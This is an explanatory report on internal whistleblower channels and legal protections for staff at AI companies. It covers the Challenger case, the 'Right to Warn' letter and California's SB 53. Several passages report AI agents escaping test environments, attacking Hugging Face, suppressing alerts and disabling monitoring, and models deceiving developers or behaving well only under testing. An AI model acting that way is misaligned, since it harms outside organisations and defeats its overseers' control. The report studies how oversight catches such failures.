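# Internal whistleblower channels and protections at AI companies

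## How information about AI risks reaches leadership, and how it gets lost

An internal whistleblower channel lets someone inside an organisation report a danger or wrongdoing to people with the power to act on it, without going through their own manager. In the United States, workers in aviation, nuclear power, food production and mining have their own federal whistleblower laws. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, found no federal equivalent for the staff of AI companies. These companies are usually the first to learn what is dangerous about their models, but the employees who discover a danger can rarely delay a release themselves, so they have to warn the people who can.

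"Whistleblowing" covers acts that differ considerably in law and in consequence. *Internal whistleblowing* means reporting a danger or wrongdoing to people inside the organisation who can act on it, outside the ordinary management line. Telling a team lead that colleagues cut a safety test short is part of an engineer's ordinary work, but writing to the board's safety committee after the team lead drops the matter is internal whistleblowing. *External reporting* means taking the concern to a regulator, legislator or other outside authority, as OpenAI employees did in July 2024 when they complained about the company to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Public disclosure* means taking it to the press or the public, as Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, did in September 2026 when he resigned and wrote on social media that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

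*Retaliation* is any adverse act against a person because they reported. It includes dismissal, but also less obvious acts such as excluding a researcher from the meetings that settle a launch date. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind; several laws define the category by computing power and revenue. A *safety framework* is a company's written rules for testing models for severe dangers and responding to the results, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A team that releases a model without a test its framework requires has broken the company's rules but may not have broken any law, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) pointed out.

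### What staff can see

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and the people running the tests are the first to know the results. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, gives the example of a company whose internal testing finds that a model can provide extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards). The company releases the model anyway. The employee who worked on the test knows about the finding, but nobody outside the company does, and perhaps nobody on its board.

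Skipped steps are even harder to see from outside. A published safety report lists the tests a team ran, but a reader cannot tell that the team had planned three weeks for one of them and got four days. Staff may also know which safeguards are weak, such as alerts that nobody reads or a filter that a colleague bypassed in an afternoon.

Regulators mostly depend on what companies disclose. Bommasani and colleagues write that most of what outsiders know about developers' practices is information the developers deliberately disclosed, either by choice or because a rule required it. They cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on public openness. The developers averaged 47% on risks and 31% on measures to reduce them. Those scores are two years old, and some states have since required companies to publish their frameworks. But a published framework describes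 what a company intends to do, not what a team did in the week before a launch. Wilson and colleagues add that government agencies have few people with the technical training to judge a model, and that models are hard to understand even for people with that training.

Directors have more legal power to ask questions than any regulator, but in practice they see what executives show them, and they can't ask about problems they don't know exist. An employee who raises a concern can be wrong, since someone close to one test may not know that another team has already fixed the problem. But employees hold information that leaders need and cannot easily get any other way.

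### How a warning weakens on the way up

Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, after "keeping mum". According to the consultancy Think Insights, people in the original experiments communicated good news more fully and spontaneously than bad news, and their sense of obligation to pass on the news varied more when it was bad. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* reports that several studies in the 1960s found people sugar-coating negative information, but that most of these studies had confounding variables. The psychologists Charles Bond and Evan Anderson argued in 1986 that people keep quiet to avoid seeming callous.

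Hierarchy also gives people reasons to withhold bad news. *Can we talk?* (2021) surveyed employees of a large healthcare organisation across three weeks about giving bad news to their supervisors. Its findings suggest that a good working relationship with the supervisor makes people less reluctant to do so. A survey at one healthcare employer can't show how often staff at AI laboratories withhold bad news. If the finding carries over, though, whether an employee passes a warning to their supervisor depends partly on how well the two get on.

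People usually soften warnings without lying. For example, an evaluator might write that a model gave usable help in six out of twenty attempts. The team lead's summary then mentions "some concerning outputs, mitigations under way", and a vice-president sees only a yellow dot on a slide. Each version is defensible, but the last one gives nobody a reason to stop a launch.

Fear keeps other warnings from being raised at all. An AI employee who answered an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another thought that going to a government body would breach the confidentiality agreements they had signed. These are individual responses, quoted in a brief that argues for new legislation and gives no figures for how common such views are. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group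 that lobbies for AI regulation, similarly told reporters after Coxon's resignation that people had been very scared of seeming too alarmist. Employees with such fears tend to share their concerns with peers instead of leadership. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, describes encrypted chats and private dinners where staff of several companies had been discussing the dangers. One Anthropic employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public."

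Release deadlines can also keep leadership from acting on warnings. In September 2026 Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, reported that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives months earlier, warning that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to the full text in DT Next, and the employees said the company added no security measures. The models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other organisations. A company spokesman said that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

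David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework, made a broader complaint when he left the following month. In an essay quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It had just done both, pausing training of its most advanced models in September and dropping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns that its own researchers had raised. So staff warnings can stop a launch at OpenAI, at least after a public disaster.

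The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-documented case of a warning that was lost on its way up to leadership. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct the night before. NASA certified each flight through four levels: contractors (Level IV), project managers (Level III), the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich (Level II), and the associate administrator, Jesse Moore (Level I). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, learned that the launch temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C). They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would stiffen and seal too slowly, and the company recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

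On a teleconference that evening, a NASA manager said the recommendation appalled him. Thiokol's managers left the call for half an hour. One of them asked the vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and they came back in favour of launching. Lund later testified that they had ended up trying to prove the joint would fail, when they usually had to prove it was safe.

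Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Level III, then decided not to take the objection to Aldrich, although his deputy had recommended doing so. NASA had asked the launch team that afternoon to call if any problem arose, and at about 11.30 that night the booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, called Aldrich. He discussed rough seas in the booster recovery area but did not mention the seals, which he regarded as a matter that Level III had resolved. At five in the morning the director of the Marshall Space Flight Center heard that there had been a concern and that everyone now agreed.

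The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched had they known all the facts. That judgement should be discounted somewhat, because it rests partly on the word of managers who had every reason to say so afterwards. It is more certain that, before that night, neither Aldrich nor Moore knew that Mulloy had waived a formal launch constraint on the joint for six flights in a row. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000.

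### The arithmetic of four levels

An AI company can easily have as many levels as NASA had. There might be a team lead, a research director, a vice-president and a chief executive between an evaluator and the board. If each of them passes on a given warning with probability 0.8, as a fairly conscientious manager might, the chance that it gets past the first level is 80%, the second 64%, the third 51% and the fourth 41%. In general, if each of *n* levels passes a warning on with probability *p*, it arrives with probability *pⁿ*. For nine warnings in ten to get through four levels, each manager would have to pass on about 97% of the warnings they receive.

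Managers surely don't treat all warnings alike, although the calculation above assumes they do. Suppose half of all warnings are easy to act on, and every manager forwards them. The other half would delay a launch, and each manager forwards one of these with probability 0.6. A team lead still forwards 80% of all warnings. But after four managers, all the easy warnings reach the board and only 13% of the others do. The board sees a steady flow of safety news and has no sign of what is missing.

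A direct channel bypasses the levels of management, but only if someone uses it. Suppose an employee tells the manager as usual and also has access to a channel that always reaches the board. Assuming the two routes are independent, the board's chance of hearing the concern rises from 41% to 47% if one employee in ten would use the channel, and to 70% if half would. The survey answers about fear therefore matter as much as the channel's design. One respondent thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective route for urgent concerns, but would have preferred a structured channel had one existed.

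Leaders may not act on a warning even when it reaches them. The two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives, so bypassing more levels of management was not an option. Researchers who study failing IT projects call leaders' failure to act on such warnings the "deaf effect", and a study summarised in Deloitte's *Ignoring bad news* suggests that the messenger's role can determine whether anyone acts. A reporting channel that ends with the executives who set the launch date does not address this problem.

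### The "Right to Warn" letter

The debate about whistleblowing in AI began in the spring of 2024, after reports that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign away the right to criticise it or lose equity they had already earned. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind and previously at Anthropic. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Because eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI, the letter is better evidence about that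 company than about the industry.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk, and will not punish such criticism by withholding financial benefits a person has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise risk-related concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
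3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise such concerns with those same bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline, as The Decoder noted at the time. The second principle went further by requiring recipients outside the company and anonymity that employees could verify.

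The signatories argued that existing legal protections were no substitute because they centre on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. In LawAI's bioweapon case, for example, California's general whistleblower statute would protect the tester who reported the model only if releasing it violated some law or regulation. (California's SB 53 has since narrowed this gap.) Staff could try to fit a safety concern into securities law by arguing that a company which broke its public safety commitments had misled its investors. But Wilson and colleagues pointed out that if a company had made no such commitments, it could build something dangerous and its employees would have no protected way to report it.

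One serious objection to protecting every disclosure is that rivals could obtain a developer's secrets by hiring one person away, as LawAI warns. Published details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. The signatories had partly conceded this in their fourth principle, which said that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first and not release confidential information unnecessarily. Until then, they wrote, employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

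## Where a whistleblower channel fits among a company's other controls

An employee who finds a danger in a model has several ordinary ways to get it fixed before turning to a whistleblower channel. AI companies discuss, test, monitor and review their models, and these controls should catch most dangers. The case for a separate channel depends on how the controls fail and how often they fail together.

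Most listed companies divide up risk management using the Three Lines Model, which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies to AI. The first line is the teams that build and ship the product, who are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists, such as compliance and security staff, who support and challenge those teams. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board. Schuett saw no public sign that frontier developers had adopted the model.

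### The controls a danger should meet

The team that finds a danger should usually be the first to discuss it. Colleagues can often tell within an hour whether a strange result comes from the model or from a broken test script, and they may fix the problem the same day. Discussion within the team works less well when the fix would make them miss a deadline, because the people judging the danger also have a stake in the deadline. It also leaves few records, so nobody outside the team can later see that someone raised a concern and dropped it.

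Pre-release testing can catch dangers that nobody on the team suspected, but Schuett lists several ways it can fail. A company may never test for the ability in question, and lab results may not predict what a model does in the world. The testers often built the model themselves and have reasons to play down a bad result. A capable enough model might also behave well only because it is being tested. A review group then weighs the results. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, reads the reports and recommends next steps to leadership, but it can only weigh what the testers wrote down.

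*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ten companies scored at least 50% for their rules on when a model may go ahead, but seven scored 10% or less for having anyone whose job is to challenge management's decisions.

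A model that a company keeps for its own use may never go through a release review. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected the most advanced systems to run first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that make them. They recommended that companies extend their safety frameworks to this internal use and set up an oversight board and a working team to supervise it.

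Monitoring covers what happens during and after a test. Automated monitors flag odd behaviour by a model, and staff file incident reports when something breaks. The monitors can't flag anything in a system they don't cover, and a person still has to decide whether an alert matters. Five of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, scored 10% or less on procedures for escalating an incident. Models can also interfere with monitoring. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's attorney general pointed out that OpenAI itself had reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents would probably find it harder to stop an employee from reporting the same behaviour.

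Compliance staff check whether teams follow the law and the company's policies, so they can catch a team that skipped a test its framework requires, but they have little basis for acting when a danger breaks no rule. Many compliance departments also answer to the company's chief lawyer, as the National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, points out, and that lawyer's client is the company. At OpenAI the compliance team also coordinates whistleblower reports, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. AIWI could not tell from the policy how independent the team is of the legal department, human resources and executives. A channel that the compliance team runs is a weak check on anything the team has already approved.

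Internal audit is well placed to find out whether a team followed its safety framework or only filled in the forms, because auditors can sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents. The head of audit tells the board how far to trust the risk estimates it gets from the chief risk officer.

Schuett proposes that whistleblowers should also be able to go to internal audit. In his example, an engineer sees early signs of power-seeking in a model, but the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The research lead has no authority over the auditors, who can take the matter to the board and advise the engineer on other steps. The information also stays inside the company, which matters when spreading it could do harm. Schuett concedes that this is not a typical job for auditors. Internal audit also slows work down, and senior managers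 often find informal ways to influence it. Few people know both auditing and AI, and an auditor trained in finance may not be able to tell whether an evaluator's finding is alarming or routine. For now the proposal is mostly theoretical. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies zero for internal audit and eight zero for having an executive risk officer, though they scored published documents, and a company may have auditors its framework does not mention.

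Outside evaluators don't face the company's launch deadlines or answer to its managers, but they see only what the company shows them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, which left out warning signs from May and June. None of the 12 companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues had promised to let evaluators report their findings without interference. Outsiders who report a problem uninvited can also struggle to get the company to act. In September 2026 the security researcher Patrick Wardle reported a serious flaw through OpenAI's official programme, and nothing happened until he contacted friends at the company and its security chief, according to DT Next.

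The board or its safety committee can stop a release or replace the chief executive, but its outside members work part-time and see mostly what executives show them. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 reportedly felt he had withheld important information, although Schuett advises caution because many details never became public. California now requires large developers to brief their directors on whistleblower reports every quarter, which gives directors one source that doesn't depend on what managers choose to mention.

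### What the main standards ask for

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It recommends that organisations build a culture in which teams communicate about AI risk, and that they have practices for identifying incidents and sharing information. It also recommends periodic review of risk management with clearly defined roles, which Schuett interprets as a reference to internal audit. The framework does not specify whether staff need a way to raise concerns without going through their managers.

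ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, includes among its controls a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system, at any point in the system's life. The accompanying guidance recommends confidential or anonymous reporting and protection from reprisals. A company seeking certification against the standard may leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

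The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which concerns the most capable models, treats speaking up as part of a healthy risk culture. Its indicators include whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them, whether the company acts on reports, and whether it tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year. In 2025, eight of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10% or less on risk culture. Even a company that met all of these indicators could have no tested way for an evaluator's warning to reach a director.

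### When the channel is what remains

Sometimes the manager is the problem, as in Schuett's example, and raising the matter within the team only reveals the complainant to the manager. In other cases, someone has bypassed a control. If a team ships a model without sending it to review, the reviewers have no report to examine and may not know that one is missing. Decision-makers may also lack a fact even though nobody has acted in bad faith. For example, an evaluator may know that a test ran with the wrong settings, while the vice-president who approved the launch believes it ran correctly.

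A whistleblower channel is poorly suited to disagreements with an informed decision. Suppose the board has read the full test results, heard the evaluator's objections and accepted the risk. An evaluator who still thinks the risk is too high can argue, put a dissent on record, resign or, within the law, speak publicly. Sending the same objection through the channel would mean asking an investigator to overrule the board on a question of judgement. If a channel takes many such cases, its staff will have less time for reports that contain new information.

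It can be hard to tell whether the people who made a decision were informed. A vice-president who saw a yellow dot on a slide was barely informed. The two OpenAI employees e-mailed executives about weak monitoring, but if the board's safety committee never heard about it, the people who could overrule those executives were still uninformed. A decision that breaks the law or the company's own safety framework belongs in the channel even if the people who made it were fully informed.

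Employees usually can't see what the board knows, so the company should not expect them to find out before reporting. It can ask them to name the fact they think the decision-makers lack. The person who receives the report can then check whether the decision-makers had it.

### When several controls fail together

Stix and colleagues recommend a "Swiss cheese-style" defence, in which a company combines several imperfect measures. This works when the measures have different weaknesses, so that one can catch what another misses.

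Suppose 1,000 dangers arise at a company, and review misses 10% of them and monitoring misses 20%. If the two fail independently, 100 dangers get past review and 20 of those also get past monitoring. Now suppose that in 5% of cases a single cause disables both, such as an executive who approves a model without a proper review and has its alerts muted. All 50 of those dangers get through. Of the other 950, review misses 95, and monitoring misses 19 of those. The rest of leadership therefore never hears about 69 dangers, 50 of them because one cause disabled both controls.

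Suppose the company then adds a whistleblower channel that produces no report in 60% of cases, because the people who know of the danger are afraid to use it or don't think of it.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Dangers leadership never hears about |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | 19 + 50 | 69 (6.9%) |
| Channel that the same cause also silences | 0.6 × 19 + 50 | 61 (6.1%) |
| Channel independent of that cause | 0.6 × (19 + 50) | 41 (4.1%) |

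A channel that fails most of the time still removes 28 of the 69 dangers if it is independent, but only 8 if it goes silent whenever the executive intervenes. Improving the other controls has a limited effect. For example, halving the share of dangers that review misses, from 10% to 5%, would reduce the 69 only to about 60.

Real channels probably fall between the last two rows. An executive who can override a review can also frighten staff into silence, even if the channel's reports go to someone else. If silence in those 50 cases rose from 60% to 90%, leadership would miss about 56 dangers. Nobody has measured these rates at an AI company, but the example suggests that effort should go into keeping the channel out of reach of the executives whose decisions staff might report.

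### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's July 2026 tests of how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), includes several of the failures described above.

AI agents at OpenAI had turned an internal server into an improvised message board. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, along with unauthorized internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. When the server failed in early July, a security team repaired it and the tests resumed. The leaders responsible for that response did not know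 about the message board, although two groups inside the company had already seen it.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. The company estimates that their current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources, that it broke its own internal policies, and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims. The opening of the complaint doesn't specify whether OpenAI ignored the signs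 or missed them. A better route for warnings might have helped if leaders missed the signs. If they ignored warnings they had already received, only someone with power over them could have made a difference.

The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and then notified Hugging Face. By OpenAI's dates, more than a week had passed since agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards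 it had strengthened since July.

The sightings in May seem to have been missed, since OpenAI says their significance did not reach the leaders in charge. A whistleblower channel would have helped only if someone on that team had understood that the messages were dangerous and that leaders didn't know. Clear escalation rules would probably have done more. OpenAI has since promised rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof was the opposite on the night before the Challenger launch, when engineers found themselves having to prove that the joint would fail.

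The staff warnings to executives look more like the other case. Employees told reporters that colleagues had for months raised concerns about model testing, and that the company brushed them aside or acted too slowly. They also said that the company's president and its chief information security officer made many of the day-to-day security decisions. A channel that ended with those two people would have added little, but one that reached the board's safety committee might have helped. The reporters did not say whether anyone had also used OpenAI's internal channels for these warnings.

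Less is known about Anthropic, whose models also broke into outside systems during tests. The US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter to its chief executive on 2 September that the company had not fully answered whether anyone, inside or outside, had warned it of such an incident. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic, or at Irregular, a firm involved in the tests, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, when Anthropic began reviewing its records. OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days earlier. By Anthropic's account, its earliest break-in dated from April and went undetected for about three months. Casar is a critic of the company, and an incomplete answer is not evidence that someone gave a warning. But outsiders cannot yet tell whether Anthropic's staff saw nothing or whether somebody saw something that was not followed up.

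### Is internal reporting a last resort, or a first one?

Staff should use a whistleblower channel when the ordinary route is blocked, has already failed or is too slow for the danger. Most concerns should never need the channel, but staff should not have to exhaust every other route before using it. In July the agents rebuilt their message board on the 8th and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by the 11th. A concern that waited for a team lead, a director and a vice-president in turn could easily have taken longer than that. Calling the channel a last resort, as people often do, also makes using it sound like a grave act, which is likely to keep people silent.

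Companies still ask staff to try normal discussion first, with good reason. The people closest to a problem can fix it fastest, and they may know something that settles the worry. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Reporting Internally & Being Retaliated Against at Work*, a guide for employees, describes the traditional best practice as building a relationship with the team that can make the change and then bringing it a thoughtful case. It suggests a central hotline or office for people who have no such relationship or whose case the team has rejected. Reporting inside the company also keeps dangerous technical details from spreading.

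People who support whistleblowers after things have gone wrong give the opposite advice. The National Whistleblower Center's *Whistleblower Hotlines FAQ* warns that a company may identify the sender of an "anonymous" report from its contents. Companies have also argued successfully in court that they could fire employees for using the company's own hotline. Company lawyers have to act in the company's interest and need not pass a complaint on to the government. The group therefore advises people to see a whistleblower lawyer before making any internal disclosure. AIWI adds that raising a concern internally may increase a person's risk, and that a company's policy gives no enforceable rights unless it explicitly says so. Both groups cite Digital Realty v. Somers, a 2018 Supreme Court ruling that the main anti-retaliation rule for securities whistleblowers does not cover someone who has reported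 only inside the company.

In a 2012 survey of 2,100 employees at Fortune 500 companies, only 1% of respondents said they had first reported misconduct outside the company, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Most went to a supervisor or higher management, and 11% contacted a hotline. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people whose tips lead to successful cases. In fiscal 2021, about 60% of the people it paid were current or former insiders, the law firm Jackson Lewis reported, and over 75% of those insiders had raised the matter internally or knew that the company was already aware. Cleary Gottlieb's *Record Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* puts the remaining insiders at roughly 16 out of 65, a larger share than in earlier years. The SEC then stopped publishing the figure without explanation, according to Platt's *Going Dark(er)*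 (2023).

These numbers are weak evidence of whether internal reporting works, because people whose companies fixed the problem had no reason to go to the SEC and so are missing from its figures.

Supporters of the warning also cite data. Bloomberg Law's *Government Whistleblower and Compliance Programs Share Same Goals* cites an analysis of nine years of data in which over 90% of the people who brought retaliation cases had reported internally first. AIWI cites a similar finding by Stephen Kohn, who founded the National Whistleblower Center, and his colleagues as a reason for caution. But a share of retaliation cases doesn't measure the risk of reporting internally, which also depends on how many people do so without ever bringing a case.

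If people who tell the company first account for 90% of retaliation cases, that doesn't show whether telling the company first is safer, because the answer depends on what share of people who report misconduct do so. If 83 of every 100 tell the company first, which is close to Bloomberg Law's figure for people who went to the SEC, they are about 1.8 times as likely as the others to end up in a retaliation case. If 99 of every 100 do, as in the Fortune 500 survey, they are only about one-eleventh as likely.

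The legal argument is stronger than the statistical one. Reporting internally can leave a person with less protection than reporting to a regulator, and it alerts the employer to the complaint. But a regulator is unlikely to act quickly enough to stop a test that is already running. Whether to report internally or to a regulator first should therefore depend on how urgent the danger is and whether the report accuses the people who would receive it inside the company.

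### What staff can do before they report

AIWI suggests that employees first consider whether senior managers probably don't know about the problem, and whether the report would conflict with the company's commercial goals. Reporting to managers is riskiest when they already know about the problem and the report would be unwelcome. It also helps to look at how the company has treated people who spoke up before, whether it publishes its whistleblowing policy, and who would evaluate the concern.

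Employees should read their contracts, because confidentiality agreements, severance terms and clauses that let a company take back equity can all affect the consequences of reporting. An independent lawyer can work out which laws apply and how to document the problem lawfully. Copying confidential files without advice can give an employer a separate reason for dismissal. AIWI runs a contact hub that connects insiders with free legal help. Its Third Opinion service lets people ask independent experts questions anonymously without disclosing confidential information, which is useful for an employee who isn't sure that a result is dangerous.

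Legal advice takes time, and in some cases waiting for it is riskier than reporting without it. An engineer who sees agents reaching the open internet should alert the on-call team immediately and call a lawyer afterwards. A researcher who believes that a vice-president hid a test result for a model due out next month has time to talk to a lawyer first.

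## Which reports are protected under United States law

A *protected report* is one for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate. Protection depends on who made the report, what it was about and who received it, so if two colleagues report the same fact to the same manager, the law may protect only one of them. California passed whistleblower rules for AI companies in 2025, and Illinois has since copied most of them. New York's AI law has no such rules, and no federal whistleblower law was written for AI companies.

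### Seven questions for any statute

Whistleblower statutes vary a lot in wording, but seven questions will get a reader through most of them.

1. Who is reporting? Some laws protect only employees, while others include contractors or people who have left.
2. What is the report about? Most laws cover violations of law. Fewer cover a danger that breaks no rule.
3. Who receives it? Statutes usually list the recipients, such as a supervisor or a government agency. Journalists are rarely on the list.
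4. What does the reporter have to believe? The usual standard is a reasonable belief, which protects someone who had good grounds but turns out to be wrong.
5. What may the employer not do? Dismissal always counts, but lost shares or a quiet transfer may not.
6. Who has to prove what? Employers seldom write down that they fired someone for speaking up, so this question decides many cases.
7. What does a reporter who wins receive? It may be the old job, lost pay, legal costs or a court order that stops the dismissal early.

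To be protected, a report must satisfy all of the first four. The last three determine how much the protection helps someone who has just lost a job.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year counts as large and has extra duties. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (January 2026) listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. More companies probably qualify now, but companies rarely publish their computing totals, so employees may not be able to tell whether the law covers their employer.

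The whistleblower rules are in the state's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces. They protect "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The code lists four such incidents:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to injury or loss of property;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
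- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Someone who tests AI models for biological-weapons risks clearly qualifies, but it is uncertain who else does. LawAI points out that the definition could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because the theft of model weights is on the list, or only the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. It expects that courts may have to decide.

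A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, or a catastrophic risk from the company's activities that creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model evading the control of its developer or user, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere, or from lawful activity by the federal government, do not count.

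Because the threshold depends on the size of the incident, it can exclude a model that would cause more expected deaths than one it covers. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people, while another is certain to contribute to one that kills 40 and injures nobody else. The expected deaths are 20 and 40, but only the first model could pose a catastrophic risk, and only if a court considered a 2% chance "foreseeable and material".

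Protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. An employee who wants to warn the state about a danger that breaks no law should therefore write to the Attorney General or use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

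Large frontier developers must also provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports by covered employees. The company must update the reporter monthly on the investigation and its response, so the channel must let the company reply without knowing who the reporter is. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in a report. The company can lawfully wait almost three months to share a report that arrives the day after a quarterly briefing, whereas the Hugging Face break-in took only days.

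An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation applies only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. LawAI warns that a person could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity through a leak, suffer retaliation and have no claim under this section. This could happen to an honest evaluator who badly misread a result.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must tell covered employees about these rights. It can keep a notice posted at work, give it to new staff and periodically send it to remote staff, or it can send everyone a written notice each year and make sure they acknowledge it. The company may not enforce a policy or contract that prevents a protected report. SB 53 does not define retaliation, so a court would have to decide whether leaving a researcher out of launch meetings counts.

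### Who has to prove what

Under SB 53, the employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action, though not necessarily the main reason. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons.

Suppose a company lays off a tester six weeks after she reports a danger and says it was cutting her team anyway. The court finds from the timing and a few e-mails that the report played some part, but thinks there is a 60% chance that she would have lost her job regardless. The employer would win if it only had to show that its account was probably true. However, it must show this by clear and convincing evidence. Courts put no number on that standard, but lawyers often think of it as about 75%, and by that measure the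 employer loses.

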